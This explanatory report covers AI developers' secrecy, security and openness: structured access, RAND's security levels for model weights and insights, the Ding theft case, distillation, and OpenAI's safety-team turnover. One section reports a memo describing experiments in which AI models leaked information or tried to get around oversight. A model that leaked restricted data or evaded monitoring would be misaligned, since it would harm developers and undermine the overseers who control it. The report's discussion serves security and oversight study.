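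Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot model that often produced offensive replies, without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online had the whole system, while the rest could do nothing with the model. Disclosure is also irreversible, and recipients can pass on what they receive. Shevlane counts GPT-2 as selective disclosure of this sort, since people who downloaded the smaller models could use them however they liked.

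Structured access needs two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the system and for what, through the model's design or through rules and vetting. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing those limits, for example by retraining the model or using its answers to train a copy. Both are easier to maintain when the model stays on the developer's servers. With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI approved users, prohibited some applications, monitored use and could change the rules later. Shevlane notes that OpenAI's reasons for this approach were partly commercial.

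These controls fail if the model's weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later.

Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the developer, which may also be selling the service. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that giving everyone the software lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others do, and that the already powerful may benefit most. He compares this to handing out more handcuffs, which would not spread the power to arrest people. This is a good reply to the claim that open release automatically spreads power, but it does not help an outside researcher whom the developer turns away before governments or independent bodies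 have set any rules. Shevlane does propose some technical help, such as letting a researcher send in an analysis tool for the developer to run on the private model and return the results.

The approach is still in use. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

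### Guidance for researchers

Most AI researchers have no say over a major release, but they decide what to put in their own papers. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, wrote *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) for them after two years of meetings. It makes six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences early, when a project is easier to change, and commend people who identify harms. Conferences and journals should check in peer review that authors have engaged with the consequences, and a separate panel with wider expertise should decide what to do about a risky paper. The panel could ask for redactions, a staged release or code access limited to vetted people.

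The separation is sensible because authors would describe fewer risks if reviewers rejected papers for them. In US aviation, NASA rather than the FAA collects pilots' reports for the same reason. The Partnership on AI also noted that a published list of misuses could guide malicious people, and suggested that authors give reviewers the full list and redact parts of it before publication.

The Partnership on AI wanted every paper to state how much computing was used, partly because this shows how many others could build a similar model. But its recommendations were voluntary, and it listed many gaps in them. The field had no agreed risk levels like those for biology laboratories and no equivalent of the US board that advises on hazardous biological research. Even that board once recommended redactions to a study and then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript. The Partnership also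 warned that companies may have legitimate safety concerns about publishing, but that these are difficult to distinguish from efforts to protect valuable intellectual property.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited both competition and the safety implications of large models, but did not say which reason applied to which omission. In its GPT-2 announcement, it had cited only safety and security.

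Shevlane and Dafoe's question about who could use the information is only partly helpful here. A spammer could not have done much with a description of GPT-4's hardware. The omitted details were most useful to those with the money and skill to train a comparable model, mostly OpenAI's competitors and perhaps some governments. OpenAI could still have had a safety reason for withholding them, since a competitor might build such a model sooner and with weaker safeguards. But a competitor's model would then cause both the harm to the public and the loss to OpenAI, so readers can infer little from the omissions alone about which OpenAI cared about more.

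Google DeepMind's policy appears more commercial, though the evidence comes from unnamed staff. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) repeats a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said they could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design used by GPT-2 and most later language models.

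Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, by the researchers' account, DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others. Such a comparison would be of little use to an attacker, so safety is an implausible reason and embarrassment a better one. DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, where the motive is less clear. The delay could have been meant to protect OpenAI's users until OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, or to avoid a public quarrel. Whether DeepMind privately told OpenAI about them would be good evidence of which motive it had.

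Secrecy may also make it harder for a developer to attract and keep staff. Fortune (2026) reports Zeki data showing that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The timing is consistent with this, but competitors were also recruiting heavily, so the rules may explain only a small part of the change.

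Outsiders can seldom tell from a missing detail why a developer withheld it, but the condition for ending the secrecy is one kind of evidence. In 2019 OpenAI published the factors it was weighing, such as how soon others would replicate GPT-2, and released the rest of the model after studying them. A six-month embargo, by contrast, ends on a set date whether or not the risk has changed. That suits protecting a competitive lead better than containing a hazard, unless someone uses the six months to prepare a defence.

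Another kind of evidence about why a company withholds material is whether it will show the material to a trusted person who does not compete with it. If the company is worried only about misuse, it should usually accept a confidential reading by a qualified reviewer, although each extra copy adds some risk of a leak. The terms it sets for outside access are also evidence. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets, which is an openly commercial reason.

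Internal records would be better evidence than either, because they could show who made the decision, whether safety staff or product staff had asked for it, and whether anyone had written down beforehand a specific way that publishing could cause harm. The Partnership on AI suggested a small step in this direction, asking authors to report any edits their company had made to a paper, but it did not know how to enforce this. How much a company loses by withholding work is a weaker guide. Withholding a finished product loses sales, but GPT-2 was not a product, and withholding it brought OpenAI a lot of publicity.

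Even proof that a company withheld research for commercial reasons would not show that the research is safe to publish. A company might hide a training method only for profit when releasing it would also help a hostile state. It might also sincerely fear misuse of a harmless result. A reviewer who could see the GPT-4 details would therefore have to judge each one separately. The amount of computing used might be fairly safe to release and useful to governments. The full training method would be riskier to release, and OpenAI would have to protect it from theft while it stayed unpublished.

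## Securing model weights and algorithmic insights, 2023 to 2026

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not announce the theft because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. But a private individual can still sell or publish stolen information, and these reasons do not take into account what a buyer could do with it.

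The other well-documented case ended in the conviction of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its custom networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. During the same period, he secretly discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

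In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that, during the months of the uploads, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The dates mattered because Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, after the uploads. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was.

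Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that Ding is appealing too. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related companies. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

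The court did not have to decide whether the theft made anyone less safe. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, and the espionage counts depended on a link to a foreign state. Those counts would not have applied if he had meant the files for a criminal group with no state behind it, however dangerous the group. Prosecution also comes after the loss. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected and reported the copying, but that the material is still gone.

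### Five kinds of attacker

The protection a developer needs depends on who might attack it. RAND (2024) proposed a framework for securing model weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The framework describes five classes of attacker by their people, time and money, and sets a matching security level for each.

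| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
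| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

Ding belongs in the third class because he already had access, though he had far less money than a criminal syndicate. RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher levels. It says a Level 1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while a Level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by states.

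RAND started with weights because a thief can use them at once. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). Weights are also relatively practical to guard, because their size, in terabytes, makes copying easier to notice or stop, and most people who use a model never need to read the file. The framework does not apply to models whose weights the developer has already published.

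Developers do not publish their security levels. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry project on Level 5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3, that a few might have begun work on Level 4, and that some were much lower. This is one person's impression from dealing with the companies. She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which RAND's Level 2 rules out.

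### Why insights are harder to guard

The hacker who read OpenAI's forum took conversations, which a framework for guarding large files does not fully cover. RAND filled this gap in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights broadly, as new techniques or know-how that make AI systems significantly more efficient, more capable, easier to deploy or better in some similar way. These include ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training, run it more cheaply or get better answers from it. The definition excludes weights, raw data, computing power and general knowledge that is already public. The software that coordinated Google's chips would therefore probably count as an insight, but the chips themselves probably would not.

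Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect:

- **Complexity and size.** Someone can memorise a short trick, but not tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** The more employees need the insight for their work, the more people an attacker can approach.
- **Medium and location.** An insight may be in code, slides, a configuration file or someone's memory, and each calls for a different kind of theft.
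- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from how a model behaves. The idea of a model that reasons at length before answering was easy to notice, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

The insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability, meaning how easily it works on other models, hardware or tasks. Its shelf life matters too, meaning how long it stays valuable before a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it. Some insights give an advantage for only weeks, so a developer could spend more on protecting one than it is worth.

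Valuable insights can be easy to steal. Workshop participants told RAND that the attention mechanism behind the transformer design was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who obtained two years of such progress, or three halvings, would need only about one eighth of the computing power for the same result. This is an upper limit, because much of that progress was published and a single stolen method would account for only part of it.

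A stolen algorithmic insight does not give the thief a working model, as stolen weights do, but the thief can apply it to every later model. Doing so requires computing power, data and skilled engineers, so a small group might gain little from a stolen training recipe unless it could sell the recipe. But methods used after training often take few resources to apply, so a small team could use them to make a publicly available model more capable.

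Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of algorithmic insights with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading US ones despite reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The example also shows that good methods can save computing power and money, but it is not evidence that anyone stole those methods.

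### Forty-four ways to lose an insight

RAND lists 44 attack routes in nine categories. It took 38 of them from its work on weights and added six.

| Category | Routes | What it covers, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | Deceiving staff or finding exposed passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Defeating the system that checks who may enter |
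| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a wrongly configured system or a poorly guarded copy |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Extracting a model through its outputs, or leaks through coding assistants |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, former employees |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Surveillance, eavesdropping, attacks on other devices |
| Physical access | 9 | Stolen equipment, break-ins, reading someone's screen |
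| Supply chain | 4 | Compromised suppliers or borrowed code |

Five of the six additions involve watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and disclosures by former employees. These matter much less for weights, because nobody can memorize a terabyte of data. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later helps to leak insights.

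Twenty experts took part in the main exercise in May 2025, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. They judged how feasible each route was for each class of attacker and how well defences would work. RAND then compared the two sets of judgements to find levels where the defences were too weak or stronger than necessary. RAND also interviewed eight experts and asked participants for comments on a draft.

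The experts considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, deception of staff and compromised software components. These routes succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. Participants gave the highest priority to human intelligence gathering, especially from employees who reveal too much in casual conversations or conference talks, which better network security would do little to prevent.

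The numerical ratings deserve less confidence than these broad findings. RAND describes its method inconsistently, saying in one place that it combined experts' yes-or-no judgements and converted them to a five-point scale, and in another that the experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5. The panel included many security specialists, but RAND lists only one participant with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was therefore reasonably equipped to judge how a thief might get in, but poorly equipped to judge how much the defences would burden researchers.

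### One training method at five levels

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the ones below it, and the developer must first secure the underlying model to an appropriate weight security level. The two levels can differ, so a company could protect its weights at Level 4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely to want the weights.

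Suppose a developer finds a better way to choose training documents for its models. The method exists as a few hundred lines of code, a short design document and the memories of five researchers, who also know which earlier versions failed.

At ISL1, the company protects all this much as any careful business would. Staff log in with two-factor authentication, and the company encrypts its disks and monitors important devices for intruders. Employees test AI systems on private internal copies. These measures hardly slow research, but many employees may still be able to open the design document.

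ISL2 makes access depend on a person's role. The company keeps a list of who may see the method and shares it only with teams that need it. Staff can't send it over insecure channels, the company controls whether its AI models train on it, and departing staff follow a set exit procedure. ISL2 also includes whistleblower protections. RAND considers these measures cheap relative to their benefit. The main inconvenience is that a researcher on another team may have to ask before reading the document.

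This is an early form of compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the information their work needs. At ISL3 it becomes formal. The method gets a sensitivity label and a codeword, and the five researchers sign a nondisclosure agreement for that compartment alone. Access can depend on circumstances as well as a person's role, and administrators get extra privileges only when they need them. Researchers can't use their own devices or removable drives for the work, and the company restricts copying and screenshots. Software monitors for confidential files leaving the network and for unusual employee behaviour.

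RAND expects people to notice the constraints at ISL3. One of the five people could no longer casually show the code to a colleague who might suggest an improvement. But these controls address what Ding did, which was to move files to a personal account over about a year. Whether they would have stopped him depends partly on which ones Google already had.

The leading developers already endorse several of these measures in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends giving people the minimum access they need, labelling sensitive information, monitoring for unusual activity, and requiring two or more administrators for security-critical tasks. ISL4 applies a similar rule to the most sensitive insights, so no researcher could open the code alone.

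At ISL4, each compartment also has its own encryption and the operating system enforces the boundaries, so even a privileged administrator in another compartment cannot read the files. The systems that use the method have no connection to outside networks, so researchers cannot use AI coding assistants that run elsewhere. Researchers may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, must report certain relationships, and face strict rules on foreign travel. The company reviews their publications and checks the researchers themselves when they leave secure workspaces. These measures would change how the whole organisation works, and some need buildings and vetting systems that take a long time to set up.

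At ISL5, the method stays inside an isolated, physically hardened facility. The researchers need government clearance or an equivalent check, can't work on the method from home, face travel restrictions, and may have to live on site. Nobody with access to one of the most sensitive compartments may have access to another. That would be a serious problem for this method, because the best choice of documents may depend on the model's size and how the company trains it. If those details were in another compartment, the researchers would have to guess or wait for an approved transfer. RAND acknowledges that the compartment rule is particularly difficult for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas, but says the company should allow no exceptions, even when critical systems are down.

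### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 and the importance of compartmentalization and guarding against insiders, but they disagreed about expensive physical protection. Some with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing a building or shielding it against electronic eavesdropping was worth the money. Most from the intelligence community thought such measures were essential against states. Each group knew its usual opponents best, and the intelligence specialists had presumably seen more attacks of this kind, though their evidence is often secret.

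The other dispute was about productivity. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would disrupt work, but they disagreed over whether a particular organisation's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption. RAND leaves the developer to decide which insights deserve protection, and does not estimate the harm that a particular theft would cause.

RAND's security levels reflect what experts think would work. No one has tested them in the field by attacking companies built to ISL2 and ISL3 and comparing the losses. RAND calls the framework a starting point. The framework does not rank the measures within a level, so a company that can afford only half of the ISL3 measures must decide for itself which ones to put in place.

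The framework is also mostly about confidentiality, and some of its measures could damage integrity or availability. ISL4 includes planting deliberate misinformation so that the company can recognise a leaked copy. If the company planted it in a record that safety staff rely on, the staff could act on a false detail. ISL4 also includes copies that expire or delete themselves, which is risky for incident records that may become useful only years later. Mandatory holidays and job rotation, which ISL4 includes to expose misconduct, could instead improve availability, because someone else has to learn the absent person's work.

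### Preparing for Level 5

The nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology runs the SL5 Task Force to find out how AI developers could reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level, without stopping their research. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people take part, including decision-makers at AI developers, national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. They are preparing a draft standard and prototypes so that a US developer could turn on SL5 security within three to six months of deciding to.

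An option like this lets developers put off the full burden until it is necessary, but only if the slow parts are ready in advance. RAND says that specialised buildings, vetted staff and separate suppliers can take years. The Task Force says that current best practice does not reach Level 5 and probably won't before AI systems automate much of AI research. If so, developers could have their most valuable insights before they can protect them from a determined state.

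The Task Force also has to decide which staff may work with which assets. Thiergart says government clearance is too slow for the industry and that many technical employees, perhaps including some in critical positions, are not US citizens. She proposes new vetting systems that non-citizens could pass. RAND leaves room for this by accepting an equivalent to clearance at ISL5, though nobody has yet shown that a faster check would be as good at finding a planted employee. Thiergart also says that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret US programmes would reduce productivity too much. Her view carries some weight because she is campaigning for stronger security and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

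### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also learn from a model without entering the developer's systems. It can use distillation, which means sending the model many prompts, recording the answers and training another model to produce similar ones. This does not require access to the weights or the training code, so compartmentalising them within the company does not prevent it. The second model may learn much of the first one's behaviour on the subjects the prompts cover, but the competitor does not necessarily learn how the developer produced that behaviour.

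Distillation is also an ordinary way for developers to make smaller, cheaper models. This makes misuse hard to recognise, because a customer who sends a million prompts may be copying the model or may simply have a large business. It is also unclear whether the model's answers would meet the trade-secret test, since the developer itself gives them to the customer.

The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of distilling models on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accusation does not establish how much copying took place or how much it helped. After the sanctions over Ding, China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

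Distillation can harm the public as well as the original developer if the copied model has dangerous abilities but lacks the original's safeguards. The copier chooses which answers to train on and could leave out the refusals. However, a copy made to answer customer-service questions may pose no such danger. The harm depends on which abilities pass to the copy. The original developer could check this by testing the copy, if it could get access.

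Developers can limit what their public services reveal, a measure that RAND includes at ISL2. For example, a service could show only the final answer and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which would give someone trying to copy the model much richer material. But an outside researcher might want that reasoning to check whether the model reached a harmful answer by accident or by following a plan. The developer could give the researcher access under an agreement instead of publishing the reasoning to everyone, though it would then have to trust one more person.

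### AI tools that can read restricted files

Compartments also depend on the software that employees use. Suppose a company lets a coding assistant search all its code to improve its answers. An employee asks why a training run behaved oddly, and the answer includes details from a restricted document that the assistant had permission to open but the employee did not. The information has leaked without anyone stealing a password or deliberately breaking a rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security practitioners at leading AI companies see this as a growing concern.

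The simplest remedy is to give the assistant no more access than the person using it has. This works when the assistant looks up a document each time, because the system can check permission first, but not when the company has trained the assistant on the document. The information is then in the weights, and any user might extract it. This is a good reason for RAND to control the use of insights as training data as early as ISL2.

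An AI system with its own access might also disclose information without a user asking for it. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive posts as possible insider risks, as it does employees. Official definitions of insider risk include accidental harm, so a model could qualify without bad intent. But many programmes refer only to "a person" or to personnel, so they may not cover AI models. The memo recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would still prevent harm if a model evaded both.

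Some of the memo's evidence comes from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour, in which models leaked information or tried to get around oversight. The memo acknowledges that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. It addresses government agencies and contractors, but its argument applies at least as well to AI developers, whose internal tools may have access to code, test results and design documents all at once. Accidental disclosure is more plausible than deliberate leaking, because it requires only a mistake and a tool with too much access.

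Restricting these tools can also harm safety, because an assistant that can search every incident record might find a pattern that no single team could see. When Anthropic used a model to search its old contractor transcripts for misuse, it needed a tool that could read all of them. A developer could give that access to one tool for one investigation and log what it read, without giving every employee's assistant the same access.

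### Keeping safety staff inside the boundary

The main argument for compartments is that no company can be sure all its employees are trustworthy. If a state places someone in a research team, ISL4 should limit that person to one group of insights. Compartments also limit the damage from a careless employee or a stolen laptop. Training people to be discreet helps prevent carelessness but doesn't stop an employee who means to steal.

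Safety staff also need the information, often for reasons they could not have predicted, but the person drawing up an access list is likely to think first of those who need it to build the model. Suppose a new model trained with the data-selection method scores unexpectedly well on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The method may have chosen more biology papers, which would make the ability real, or it may have added the test's own questions to the training data, which would make the score misleading. The evaluators can't tell which without information about the method, and they may not know it exists.

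This sort of failure has happened without formal compartments. Before the Three Mile Island accident, people in several organisations knew about the danger shown at Davis-Besse, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not account for the feedback platforms where the company's filters were off. Stricter boundaries would make such gaps more likely, and secrecy would make them harder for anyone outside the compartment to notice.

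ISL5 makes the conflict worse. If nobody may have access to more than one top compartment, no single safety reviewer can examine how secret methods from different compartments work together. The company could assign a different reviewer to each compartment, but neither would see the combined risk unless they could compare findings. The rule against exceptions during a system failure could also delay people trying to contain an incident.

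The company can avoid most of this conflict by separating the contents of a record. The evaluators in the example need to know that the method for choosing documents changed, which subjects it favours and whether it could have picked up test questions, but they don't need its code. Someone inside the compartment could write that down in a page. However, that person would decide what matters and might leave out the fact that would have worried an evaluator.

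A safety reviewer inside each important compartment would be a better check, provided the reviewer had authority to pass specific concerns to safety staff outside it and did not report to the team that developed the method. The company could also log every access request it refuses, so that whoever oversees the system could see a run of refusals to evaluators or incident investigators. Each additional reviewer is another person an attacker could bribe or deceive, but this adds little risk if dozens of engineers already have access.

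Tight secrecy is easiest to justify for working code and detailed training recipes, which directly help a capable thief and which few overseers need in full. It is much harder to justify for the record of a fault that the company has fixed, even a fault in a secret method. A thief has little use for that record, but evaluators could use it, and they can't see it if the company locks it away with the code because both carry the same codeword.

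## Staff departures and secrecy agreements, 2024 to 2026

When an employee leaves an AI developer, the developer loses whatever that person knew and never wrote down. An employee who knows of a danger may also have signed an agreement not to tell outsiders who could act on it. One resignation can cause both problems if former colleagues lose touch with the person and the agreement still applies. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since 2024.

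### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out within four years how to make superintelligent systems safe. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the company promised the team 20 percent of its computing power but dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its wider research. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

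The AGI Readiness team studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. In his farewell message to staff, reproduced in the AI and politics newsletter Obsolete, Brundage wrote that the economic researchers were moving to the new chief economist and everyone else to other teams. He was also helping Joshua Achiam transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. A colleague who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities left soon afterwards, partly because the team had closed.

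In February 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became "chief futurist". A spokesperson attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Any project Brundage had passed to Achiam therefore needed another team within about 16 months. By August Achiam had left as well.

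Accounts differ on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models pose catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had done so at the end of July and given subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI described this as streamlining before a public share sale, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). But on 18 August OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) retracts the site's earlier story and says that, as Engadget understands it, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

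The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared its preparedness work, so at least some of the dispersal was more than a year old. The leadership changed often. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in spring 2025 to work on healthcare. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, led the team for about five months.

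### Where to put the people who assess risk

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. He told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a reasonable aim, because a team that sees a model only just before launch may find faults when they are harder to fix. The Next Web wrote that people can end up filing warnings with a central risk team instead of acting on them, and that the team's members may know less about a model than the people building it. Specialists who work beside the engineers are also more likely to hear about an odd result that nobody thought worth reporting.

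Critics reply that safety staff who report to a head of research have less power to delay a product that the research side wants to finish. If separate people assess biology and cybersecurity, each may judge a model's risk acceptable while nobody considers what someone could do with both abilities. Jain could combine their findings, since they all report to her, but only if they pass on their doubts as well as their scores. A single team also makes it easier to tell afterwards who made a decision and what they knew.

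What OpenAI did next is weak evidence for either side. In early August 2026 it slowed work on a model whose cyber abilities might have reached a critical level, so having dispersed staff evidently did not prevent the company from acting with restraint. However, OpenAI has not said who made that decision. It might have come from the new arrangement, from people who had learned the work under the old one, or from executives reacting to that summer's security incidents.

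Placing specialists in the research teams therefore seems defensible if one named person keeps the combined record and can take concerns past the head of research. Without such a person, each reorganisation leaves the next team to work out what the last one promised. One former employee told Obsolete that this was already hard: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

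### What leaves with the staff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that, by his estimate, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. He thought people were giving up individually rather than leaving together.

Obsolete checked the author lists of four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, one of them about the policy implications of GPT-2. Of the 29 authors who were at OpenAI when the papers came out (some possibly counted twice), five still worked there in October 2024. Five years is a long time at a start-up, so this is only modest evidence of unusual turnover. But it means that few people at the company could still explain from memory why it released GPT-2 in stages.

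The departures continued in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* says Bakalar was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. Someone with no colleague in the same field would probably rank high on the nuclear industry's scale for such losses, unless their work was well documented.

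Agarwal had also chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that decides which protections a model needs. OpenAI had planned for turnover in that post by changing the chair every year, which a spokesperson said would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. Rotation means that more than one person learns the job, but a new chair may not know why a predecessor accepted a particular risk unless the committee records its reasons along with its decisions.

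Other developers have also lost senior people, but most reported cases involve individual researchers changing jobs rather than companies closing safety teams. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon quit, and that four co-founders left the start-up Thinking Machines within a year. One of the four, Lilian Weng, was head of safety systems at OpenAI until November 2024 and was reportedly returning there to work on AI systems that help improve later ones.

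Moves like these keep general skills within the industry, but not knowledge of each company's own history. Scandinaro's experience at Anthropic was presumably useful at OpenAI, and the public may be safer if the company with the most dangerous model can hire the best person to assess it. But he could not properly have brought Anthropic's confidential records with him.

Axios says that frequent departures interrupt projects and erode institutional knowledge, but neither it nor Obsolete names a method or record that a company lost, so the harm is plausible but not demonstrated. Outsiders would probably not see such a loss when it happened. The US nuclear weapons agency did not discover that it could no longer make Fogbank until it needed more, and an AI developer might not notice a gap until it tried to repeat an old test or explain an old decision.

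### Agreements not to speak

Kokotajlo also made OpenAI's exit terms public. The company required departing employees to sign lifelong nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). According to Obsolete, this had been the practice since at least 2019, and equity often made up most of an employee's pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to the news site Vox in May 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

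A nondisclosure agreement prohibits someone from passing on confidential information, which may well be dangerous or valuable. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits criticism of the company, even when it rests entirely on public facts, so it is hard to justify on grounds of security or trade secrecy. It can also make a former employee's silence hard to interpret, because they may have no concerns or may have signed such an agreement.

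In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that their secrecy terms were too broad to let them raise safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories also found ordinary whistleblower laws of little use, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI's withdrawal of its non-disparagement terms therefore solved only part of their problem.

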